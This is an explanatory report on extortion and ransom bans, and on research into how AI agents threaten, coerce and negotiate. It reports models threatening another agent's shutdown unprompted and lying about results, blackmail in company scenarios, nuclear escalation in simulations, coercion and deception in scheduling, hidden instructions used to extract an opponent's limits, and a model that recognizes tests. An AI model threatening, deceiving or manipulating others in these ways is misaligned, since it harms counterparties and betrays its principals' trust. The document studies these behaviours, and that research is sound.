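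Some victims would also pay in secret. In the running example, paying saves the restrained group 17.5 units, so to deter payment, a fine has to cost the group more than that on average. If the authorities discover only one secret payment in four, the fine has to exceed 70 units, which is more than the group owns. Secret payments would deprive the police of information, and attackers could demand more money by threatening to reveal the illegal payment.

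Jenkins thinks it would be difficult to prosecute families for paying to free kidnapped relatives, and that many people would find a law against it repugnant. Officials warned at least two families of Americans held in Syria that they could face prosecution for paying a ransom. In 2015, President Obama confirmed that the government would not prosecute families for doing so.

The case for banning payments is stronger for public bodies than for families or small companies. Auditors can check public bodies' budgets, which makes secret payments harder, and governments can help them recover. A law also makes it harder than a pledge does for officials to give in under pressure, one of the problems Lapan and Sandler identified, although a legislature can still repeal the law after a disaster.

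### Refusal or better backups?

Ransomware victims have become much less likely to pay, mostly without any ban on payments. Backups may explain part of this. If a backup reduces the restrained group's loss from 30 units to 10, the group will refuse a demand for 12.5 whether or not it has a policy of refusing, because paying would be the larger loss.

Galinkin cites research by Laszka and colleagues showing that coordinated investment in backups can also deter ransomware. However, Fang and colleagues find that a backup can cost its buyer more than the buyer gains from it. Since some of the benefit goes to others, organizations may buy fewer backups than would be best for everyone. A subsidy could correct this without leaving any victim worse off for refusing to pay.

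Backups can't stop attackers from publishing what they stole, so they don't directly explain why so few of Coveware's clients now pay when attackers have only stolen data. Coveware attributes this to distrust of the gangs' promises, which is different from refusing on principle or to protect others. Gangs that specialize in data theft still accounted for a large share of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, so even very low payment rates had not driven them out of business.

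Researchers could measure the effect of a ban on ransom payments by comparing similar public bodies in places with and without one. Suppose the payment rate falls from 40% to 5% in a state that introduces a ban, and from 40% to 25% in a neighboring state that doesn't. If backups and other defenses improved equally in both, the ban explains 20 of the 35 percentage points. To learn whether it also reduced attacks, researchers would need to count attempts, including failed ones, instead of relying on the gangs' lists of victims.

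Any evaluation of a payment ban would also have to account for other changes made at the same time. The British government plans to support its ban with £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves and recover from attacks. If attacks fall afterwards, that money might be the reason.

A change in attackers' expectations that has nothing to do with security would be even more useful. *Captivating News in Colombia* (2020) examines whether news coverage of a proposed prisoner exchange in the early 2000s raised hopes of a deal within FARC, a Colombian rebel group, and so affected its kidnappings. It uses disasters in other countries to separate the effect of the news from other influences on the conflict. Researchers could study ransomware in a similar way if a court unexpectedly suspended a payment ban, since victims' backups would be no better or worse the next day.

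Reporting laws could supply some of the missing data, depending on who has to report. Australia requires reports only from victims that pay, so its records can't show what share of victims refuse. The British plan would require medium and large organizations to report attacks whether or not they pay. If victims also had to report whether they had working backups, researchers could compare equally well-prepared organizations that the ban covers with those it doesn't.

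## How do AI agents make threats and respond to them?

People made the decisions in every case described so far, but software now does some of the bargaining. An AI agent is a language model that can act for someone, for example by sending messages or agreeing to prices. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use such agents in deals with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

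Researchers have tested whether agents threaten others without being told to, whether they give in to threats, and whether more capable agents get more out of weaker ones. An agent could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, an agent that never threatens others may still give in when threatened.

### Threats nobody asked for

Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML) built Manager Coercion Bench (2026) to test what an AI agent does when a colleague won't work. The agent works at a fictional analytics company and needs a small piece of work, such as a tidied data file, from another AI agent called Atlas. Nobody else can do the task, and the company will shut Atlas down if it doesn't perform. Atlas politely refuses every time. The first agent can write to Atlas again, report the task as done, or report it as failed. It labels each new message with one of nine levels of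 pressure, from rewording the request to threatening Atlas's existence. Its instructions never ask it to apply pressure.

CaML first tested six models: GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each attempted ten tasks three times. In the main version, the agent was a fellow worker with no authority over Atlas. The four non-Anthropic models threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations (74%), and Anthropic's two did so in one of 60. These figures cover only the original six models. CaML has since tested newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5.

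Agents made such threats much more often as managers than as fellow workers. With the list of pressure levels hidden, the same four models made them in 166 of 240 conversations as managers (69%) and in 109 of 240 as fellow workers (45%). The rate for fellow workers was lower than when the list was visible, which suggests that seeing the list may have prompted some of the threats. Giving agents an easy way to report failure almost stopped Grok and Gemini from lying about the result, but it didn't stop the threats.

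Some of these messages may be warnings in Elhauge's sense, because the company was going to shut Atlas down anyway if it didn't do the work. The messages also demanded work rather than money or territory. Since Atlas never gives in, the test can't show whether threats work. It does show that several leading models made severe threats over a trivial office task without being asked to. Anthropic's tests in 2025 had already found that leading models would sometimes use blackmail in made-up company scenarios.

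### Nuclear crises between language models

Only one side can make threats in Manager Coercion Bench, but in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), both sides had nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states in 21 games, including one game for each model against a copy of itself. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose their real action. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation randomly replaced some choices with more aggressive ones, and only the player whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

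Threats were common but rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that covers both threats and strikes. When a player used a nuclear weapon, opponents de-escalated less than a fifth of the time. The few successes came from players that had already shown they would follow through. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

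The players' apparent policy of total refusal didn't stop the threats. But no player had committed to refusing or told its opponent that it would, so the games don't test whether announcing such a policy deters threats. The scenarios also gave the players reasons to be stubborn, since some leaders were told that backing down would bring further losses or that their opportunity might not come again.

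GPT-5.2's record is more relevant to restrained groups. In games without a deadline, it held back, and it lost all four it played against other models despite having the stronger nuclear force. Payne argues that its opponents escalated because they had learned to trust it not to respond aggressively. They won by taking territory rather than by demanding payment, so this was not extortion. Still, it is a small example of the danger Bob would face if he gave up his deterrent as well as his ability to extort.

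With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games. In one of the eight, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign. Payne can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from other differences between the scenarios, because no scenario was run both with and without a deadline. Still, an opponent that assumed GPT-5.2 would always show restraint would have been badly wrong.

### Giving in under pressure

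*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) tested whether pressure works when two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their users. The researchers told one assistant, the influencer, to get its preferred time by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they also gave it ways to penalize the other assistant, the target. They ran six influencer models against three target models, 100 times for each pair and method.

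| Influencer's instructions | Won its preferred time | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |

When told to negotiate fairly, influencers got their preferred time in only 2.7% of runs. Coercion therefore won far more often, but it also wrecked many of the negotiations. (The coercion runs allowed eight messages instead of twelve, so the share without a meeting may be too high.)

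The influencer scored 1 point for its preferred time, half a point for an acceptable one, and nothing for a bad time or no meeting. If almost all the other fair negotiations ended in an acceptable time, the influencer averaged about 0.51 points with fairness and about 0.54 with coercion. Coercion raised its score only slightly, and whenever it failed, both users lost their meeting.

This follows from the partial-refusal formula. Compared with getting an acceptable time, winning gains the influencer half a point and a breakdown loses it half a point, so pressure is worthwhile only if targets give in more than half the time. These targets gave in only slightly more often than that. The same success rate would be much more rewarding in the running example, where the threatener gains 12.5 units from a success and loses only 5 from a failure, for an average gain of about 4.5 units per threat.

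Most of the breakdowns came when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target. It tended to offer a compromise, and the influencer tended to hold out for more. The researchers had ordered the influencer to apply pressure whatever the target was like, so Sonnet 4.6's refusal to concede more risked a breakdown and couldn't discourage the next attempt. The same firmness might have discouraged someone who responds to incentives.

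These figures measure the effect of an instruction to coerce, which isn't quite the effect of a threat, because two of the six influencers, both Claude models, almost never threatened anyone even when told to. Across all of Smith and colleagues' coercion tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. Coercion had weaker and less consistent effects when the target was a reviewer, and the reviewer never gave a threat as its reason for approving something.

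Smith and colleagues didn't vary the size of the threatened harm, so their results can't show whether agents weigh a demand against what they stand to lose. A closer test of the theory would give the target 60 units, demand 12.5 of them, and vary both the threatened harm (H) and the probability of attack after a refusal (p). A target that weighs the demand against its expected loss would start paying when p × H rises above 12.5. A target that always refuses, or that pays anyone who sounds frightening, would behave the same way at every value of p and H.

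### Better bargainers

An agent could also lose resources simply because the other side negotiates better. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, bargained over treaties or chose which public projects to fund. More capable models made deals that were better for the two sides combined, but also took more from weaker opponents. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably help it.

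A thesis version, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), judged fairness in the first two games by Nash's bargaining solution. It found the clearest signs of exploitation in dividing items and in diplomatic agreements. But the paper found that treaty bargaining held up better than the other games when agents differed in ability, so it isn't clear which kinds of negotiation are safest for a weak agent.

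*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise found that stronger models consistently got more from weaker ones. But in 9,840 negotiations between nine models, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that a model's developer was a better predictor of who would gain than its ability rank was. The split depended most on how patient the agent's instructions told it to be.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT competition in which 253 entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, which isolates the effect of the instructions. In about 120,000 negotiations (more than 180,000 in the version published in 2026), friendly agents reached more deals. When agents made a deal, friendly ones got less of the value and dominant ones got more. One entrant told an agent to use ruthless tactics and care only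 about winning. According to MIT Sloan, the agent's opponents often walked away, so it struggled to win much.

Those opponents could walk away no worse off than before they talked, which is why a bargaining advantage is not extortion. If the restrained group negotiates over a joint project worth another 20 units, a brilliant opponent might take almost all of the 20, but the group still has its 60. None of these studies of unequal ability shows that stronger agents are better at extortion.

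A more capable agent could still help an extorter set its price. Another successful entrant in the MIT competition used hidden instructions in its messages to trick opponents into revealing their private limits. Ransomware gangs lose money when they misjudge what a victim can pay, and they would avoid this if the victim's agent revealed its limit.

### Can an agent stick to refusing?

The restrained group could instruct its agent never to pay, and such an instruction can change the agent's behavior. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, found that some older models tended never to give in to threats while others gave in even to pointless ones, and rewrote the models' prompts to change this. But a different prompt may also make the group's agent pay.

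The other prompt could come from the threatener. Suppose an agent gives in to 1% of cleverly worded messages, and the threatener can try 100 of them on its own copy of the agent's model before contacting the target. If the attempts are independent, the threatener has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. Practicing in private takes little effort, and the target never hears about the failures.

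An owner who can rewrite an AI agent's instructions after a threat arrives has the same temptation to pay as a government whose citizens have been kidnapped. The agent then adds nothing to the owner's commitment not to pay. A policy of refusing to pay binds the owner only if the owner can't change it in time, for instance because the developer trained it into the model or because someone else has to approve any payment.

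Training may also make a policy more robust. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a medium-sized model by rewarding it for the economic value of its deals. The model held up against hostile opponents where general-purpose models often failed. However, an agent rewarded for good deals might learn to pay whenever the demand looks smaller than the loss from an attack, and a refusal policy has to keep refusing in those cases.

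### What the threatener can verify

Threateners can test a public model to see whether it refuses. In the running example, threats are no longer worth making once the target gives in less than two times in seven. A model that gave in exactly that often would refuse ten independent threats in a row only about 3% of the time, so ten straight refusals are fairly good evidence that threatening the model is not worthwhile.

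A threatener that has tested the model will still face an agent with private instructions. The owner may have told the agent to refuse small demands and pay large ones, or to consult a human when lives are at risk. CaML's results show how much behavior can change when only the agent's role changes. A long record doesn't settle how an agent will respond either, as GPT-5.2's opponents found. Even if each side could read the other's code, they would still have to decide which of them should give way.

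Smart contracts could make some promises easier for both threateners and targets to check. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes how an extorter could use one without attacking anybody. Suppose the restrained group would lose 30 units if a neighbor closed a canal. The threatener locks 5 units into a program that will pay the neighbor to close the canal unless the group hands over 12.5 units first. Once the units are locked in, the threatener can't change its mind. If 5 units is enough to persuade the neighbor, the group faces the same loss as in an attack. The work is theoretical, but Ramírez and colleagues note that such contracts already let software agents make binding commitments.

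The group could use the same tool to bind itself to refuse. If its agent deposits 18 units that it will forfeit by paying, then a payment of 12.5 costs it 30.5 in total, more than an attack would. Anyone can inspect the deposit. But this works only if the program detects the payment, and the two sides may find a way to hide it.

### One policy in many copies

When an AI agent gives in to a threat, observers learn something about every copy of the same model, whereas when a human negotiator gives in, they learn mainly about that person or the organization behind them. If a thousand owners use copies with similar instructions, a message that extracts 12.5 units from one owner could extract 12,500 units in total from all of them. A visible refusal is also evidence about the other copies, so it could protect owners who have never faced a threat.

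This makes paying more harmful to others than it would be if the target were isolated. An owner who overrides the policy saves 17.5 units but makes the other 999 look like easier targets. A developer, like a kidnap insurer, is in a better position to resist because some of the later victims will be its own customers. It could build refusal into the model and stop owners from turning it off, but it would then be deciding for owners, in advance, that a hospital's agent may not pay even when paying would save patients.

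Copies also help threateners. With ten later targets, spending 5 units on an attack was worthwhile if it made each target more than four percentage points more likely to pay. If copies of the same agent will make a thousand later threats, the increase only has to exceed 0.04 percentage points. This assumes that targets can tell which model is threatening them and expect its copies to behave alike. Threateners may want to advertise their model's identity after a successful attack and hide it after backing down.

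Two copies of the same model can still escalate against each other if their shared policy is aggressive. In Payne's games, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, but two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. There was only one such game per model, so the particular scenarios may also have strongly affected the outcomes.

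### From simulations to real resources

The agents in these experiments had little to lose, since Atlas couldn't really die, the meetings had no participants, and the nuclear wars destroyed nothing. Models may also act differently when they recognize a test. CaML could read the full reasoning of only one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which noticed that it might be in a test in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager. It tended to escalate to the most severe threats in those conversations, so recognizing a test might have encouraged them. As a fellow worker, it noticed this in only 4 of 30 conversations but threatened almost as much, so it's hard to dismiss the threats as playacting.

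The simulations also leave out some reasons real companies have to restrain their agents. A firm whose purchasing agent threatened to sabotage a supplier could face a lawsuit and lose the supplier. States and criminal gangs have less to fear from courts, and the same might be true of groups competing in a future without a common legal system.

Commercial pressure could also make threats more common. If developers train agents for profit in markets where threats work and are seldom punished, the agents may learn to make them, even if the original models rarely did. Tests of existing models provide little evidence about this because they measure behavior before such training.

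The evidence is thinnest on whether a commitment to refuse deters threats. CaML's target always refuses, but the agent facing it doesn't know this beforehand and loses nothing by making a threat. To test this, researchers could let agents choose their own targets, penalize them for carrying out threats, and tell half of them that a particular target will never give in. If the informed agents threatened that target less often, its commitment would be protecting it, but if they threatened it just as often, the target would suffer all the harm of refusing without deterring anyone.

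## Can an AI agent be designed so that threats against it do less harm?

A threatener may still attack a target that has announced it will never give in, so some researchers look for ways to make a carried-out threat do less damage. One idea is to give an AI agent a surrogate goal, an added goal that doesn't matter to the agent's owner but gives threateners something harmless to target. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a web page from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the next year.

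### How a surrogate goal works

Suppose a shop owner lets an AI agent handle the shop's negotiations. A rival tells the agent to suspend the shop's advertising campaign, or the rival will spend $100 on attack ads that could do the shop real damage.

Before any threat is made, the owner can make the agent care as much about preventing a threatener from burning $100 of its own money as about preventing it from spending $100 to hurt the shop. The rival can then threaten to burn $100 instead of running attack ads. The agent treats both threats the same, so it gives in equally often. Carrying out either threat would also cost the rival $100, so it has no reason to prefer the ads. The owner can give the rival a reason to prefer threatening to burn money by having the agent give in very slightly more often to that threat. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the rival loses $100 and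 the shop is unharmed.

In the running example, if the threatener burned 5 of its own units, the restrained group's agent would treat this like an attack that destroyed 30 of the group's units. The table lists the threatener's units first.

| | Threat to attack | Threat to burn 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives in** | 52.5, 47.5 | 52.5, 47.5 |
| **Agent refuses and the threatener follows through** | 35, 30 | 35, 60 |

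Suppose the agent gives in 80% of the time. The threatener then averages 49 units whether it threatens to attack or to burn money. But when it threatens to burn money rather than to attack, the group's average rises from 44 units to 50, and average destruction falls from 7 units to 1.

A surrogate goal makes failed bargaining less destructive, but it doesn't protect the target's share of influence. The group would have kept all 60 units if nobody had threatened it, but it still hands over 10 on average. Whenever the agent gives in, the threatener's share rises from 40% to 52.5%, as it would have without the surrogate goal. The method can't avoid this, because if the agent gave in less often to threats of burning money, the threatener would go back to threatening attacks.

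### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party better off (or at least no worse off) whatever their original strategies were. Ordinary compromises are harder to agree on because each side compares the compromise with what it expected to get. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of two drivers in a game of Chicken, who may each expect the other to swerve, so neither will accept a coin toss to decide who does. They could accept a safe Pareto improvement without agreeing on whose expectation was right.

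Simulated conflict is another example. Suppose two groups dispute 20 units, and a war would destroy 10 units belonging to each of them. They bargain as they otherwise would, but if talks fail, they simulate the war instead of fighting it, and the winner takes the 20 units. A group with a 60% chance of winning the war has the same chance in the simulation, but neither side loses its 10 units. DiGiovanni mentions the historical precedents of single combat and "counting coup", in which Plains warriors won honor by touching an enemy and getting away.

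The loser has to honor the result, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that a court can check afterwards. In their "token games", each side chooses a symbolic move, and a contract states what each combination of moves obliges them to do. The contract replaces each outcome the two sides might have reached on their own with one that leaves at least one side better off and neither worse off.

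Such a contract isn't always possible. In the running example, suppose the threatener chooses whether to bind itself to attack and the group chooses whether to pay. By Sauerberg and Oesterheld's conditions, no token game can help, even with side payments. The contract has to keep each side's stakes in proportion, so that both still bargain as they would have without it. Two of the possible results, the 40–60 split and the 52.5–47.5 split, waste nothing, so the contract can't improve either for one side without hurting the other. With those two results fixed, softening the attack would change the proportions.

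An outside investor can solve this problem. The two sides agree that if their moves would have led to an attack, they will stay at peace and give the investor the 35 units that the attack would have destroyed. They then have 35 and 30 units, the same as after an attack. An investor who thinks this outcome has a 20% chance should pay up to 7 units for the contract in advance. The two sides split this payment equally and keep it whatever happens. But the threatener has to sign the contract before the bargaining starts, whereas a surrogate goal doesn't require the threatener's agreement because it changes what the group's own agent cares about.

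### Teaching language models a surrogate goal

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported what they believed was the first experiment on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumors about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumors would have cost the restaurant. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

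The researchers first had to rewrite the prompts for models that seemed never to give in to threats or that gave in even to pointless ones. An agent that ignores every threat already treats them all alike, which would have made the test trivial. The researchers suspect that pointless threats worked because threats that look pointless in the models' training text usually turn out to matter to somebody. The longer prompt told the models to ignore ineffective threats and give in to highly effective ones, so it partly created the "default" behavior in the experiment.

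They then tried four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- A single prompt explained the idea and told the model to treat threats of burning money like ordinary threats.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught a model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- A three-step method had the model look for a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version.
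- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

A method succeeded if the model gave in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the matching ordinary threat. For each scenario, the researchers collected 20 answers to each threat and squared the difference between the two rates of giving in. They averaged the squares over all scenarios and corrected for sampling error to get a score. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points.

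Fine-tuning came closest to a perfect match. The three-step method was nearly as close, and the single prompt did much worse. However, the three-step method gave results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios because GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats.

An agent with a surrogate goal might also waste effort on that goal when nobody is making threats, for example by campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. A test for this used 1,216 situations in which the agent could stop money from burning.

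| Method | Approximate change in behavior when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | 9 points |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 points |

The single prompt also lowered some models' scores on standard tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Overall, the researchers favored the three-step method.

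The fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, trained in April 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. A more basic limitation is that the threats came from a fixed script, so the experiment shows that an agent can act on a surrogate goal but doesn't test whether a threatener would target that goal. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

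### Would a threatener aim at the surrogate goal?

The threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that people judge what an agent values largely by what it does. If the surrogate goal is to prevent money from being burned, an agent that never spends anything on it won't seem to care about it, but one that does is wasting its owner's resources. Baumann hopes that advanced AI systems could avoid this tradeoff by making their goals visible to everyone.

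Even if the threatener can see the agent's goal, it may doubt that the goal will last. Once the threat is only to burn money, the owner loses nothing by refusing and would like to tell the agent to ignore it. The goal, like a policy of refusing, therefore works only if the owner can't easily overrule the agent. A threatener that expects the owner to interfere will threaten to attack instead.

A threatener may also know something about its own costs that the target doesn't. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem. As in Nash's model, a threatener in the running example demands 12.5 units when its threat is fully credible. The group can make the surrogate goal more attractive by letting the threatener burn fewer units for the same effect, but the threatener then demands more. If burning 3 units works as well as an attack that costs the threatener 5, the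 demand rises to 13.5.

Suppose the threatener's loss from each threat varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and only the threatener knows the exact losses. The average loss from an attack is 5 units. The last two columns show the average harm the surrogate goal spares the group if threateners carry out 20% or 2% of their threats.

| Average cost of the surrogate threat | Chance that the threatener chooses it | Average increase in the demand | Harm avoided (20%) | Harm avoided (2%) |
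|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 92% | 1 | 5.5 | 0.6 |

The less harmful surrogate threat is clearly worth the larger demand if threateners carry out a fifth of their threats. If they carry out only one in fifty, the group loses more than it saves, and the other version barely breaks even. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful where bargaining often fails or where failure would be catastrophic.

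The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* recommends a surrogate goal unrelated to anything the owner values. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murder, for example, a death threat against the owner would target both that goal and the owner's survival. Even with an unrelated goal, a threatener might target both goals to make its threat as frightening as possible.

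Some threateners would reject the substitute however well the owner designs it. A threatener that cares only about its share of influence, or one that hates the target, would still rather attack. For the first, burning 5 of its own units would lower its share from 40% to about 37%. Surrogate goals are meant for extortion in the strict sense, where the threatener has no interest in the harm itself.

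### Cheaper conflict, larger demands

People who expect conflict to be harmless may bargain more aggressively. A surrogate goal leaves the threatener's own loss from conflict at about 5 units, but simulated conflict could reduce it to zero. That would raise the demand in Nash's model from 12.5 units to 15, and partial refusal would no longer deter the threatener. The target may also become more stubborn, and a threatener that foresees this may insist on keeping its real weapon.

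DiGiovanni replies that an agent should take part in a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to demand more. The agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2026, offers two definitions of this condition. *Participation independence* means that an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

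Suppose a threatener demands 15 units from every target because it expects most of them to have surrogate goals, but would have demanded 12.5 from a target it knew had none. This threatener satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition agents would insist on. Foreknowledge independence is stricter and could be hard to meet, because the expectation that conflict will be harmless might influence how developers train an AI system years before it negotiates with anyone.

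The order of decisions may matter for the same reason. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands has reason to keep them moderate, because it cares about the threats they might provoke. If the owner sets the demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later make conflict harmless, the owner has less reason to be moderate.

### When both sides would agree

A change that would help everyone can still fail if each side insists on a different version of it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared several types of safe Pareto improvement in 50,000 random two-player games of each size. Allowing side payments made improvements much more common, but also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which one to adopt.

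*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for agents that are computer programs and can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If the defaults would lead to a wasteful result, each program lists outcomes it would accept instead. If any outcomes are on both lists, the programs choose from those. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

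The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, each side is willing to list enough outcomes to guarantee both sides a minimum. Each side's minimum is what it would get in the efficient deal it likes least. This protects a target from the waste of a conflict, but not from an extreme demand. If the possible deals in the running example range from no payment to a payment of 12.5 units, the threatener ends up with at least 40 units and the group with at least 47.5, compared with 35 and 30 after an attack. But if the possible payments go up to 30 units, the group's guaranteed minimum drops to 30, the same as after an attack.

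The minimum shouldn't encourage stubbornness, because it gives a side no more than it could have had by conceding everything. Still, the proof depends on strong assumptions:

- Each program can check exactly how the other would have responded in different circumstances.
- Both sides commit at the same time.
- Neither side expects the other to bargain harder against it for offering a fallback.

In their agenda, DiGiovanni questions all three. In practice, one side may commit first and announce it. An agent may also base its demands on a crude fact about its opponent, such as whether the opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and so punish opponents that do. DiGiovanni also acknowledges a flaw in the 2024 method, which offers the fallback unconditionally and so leaves an aggressive opponent with little to lose. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's behavior may be a simple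 fix, though DiGiovanni has not confirmed that it works.

Developers might also rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal if it couldn't reach any humans during a conflict. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals in that case. The exception would need careful limits, since a system with bad goals could present some other value change as a surrogate goal.

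### Surrogate goals or refusal?

A committed refusal makes threateners less hopeful of getting what they demand, while a surrogate goal reduces the damage done when the target refuses. To compare them, suppose that 20% of threateners threaten the group whatever its policy, and the rest threaten it only if they expect to profit. Both types carry out their threats if the group refuses.

| The group's policy | Expected transfer | Expected destruction |
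|---|---|---|
| Give in 80% of the time | 10 | 7 |
| Give in 80% of the time, with a surrogate goal | 10 | 1 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 7 |
| Always refuse, with a surrogate goal | 0 | 1 to 7 |

The surrogate goal prevents most of the destruction but doesn't reduce the transfer. Always refusing eliminates the transfer, but the destruction it leads to depends on how many threateners ignore the policy. If 5% do, the destruction averages 1.75 units, not much more than with the surrogate goal. If 40% do, it averages 14 units, twice as much as when the agent gives in 80% of the time.

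The first two rows also assume that every threatener accepts the harmless target. If half of them ignored it, the surrogate goal would only reduce the destruction to 4 units. Letting threateners burn less money for the same effect would persuade some of them to accept the harmless target, but would slightly increase the transfer.

The last row is the most uncertain. A group that never gives in can still announce that it regards burning money as just as bad as an attack, but it can't offer the threatener a better chance of payment for choosing the harmless option. The threateners its refusal doesn't deter may include many who want to do damage, and those who do have the least reason to burn their own money instead.
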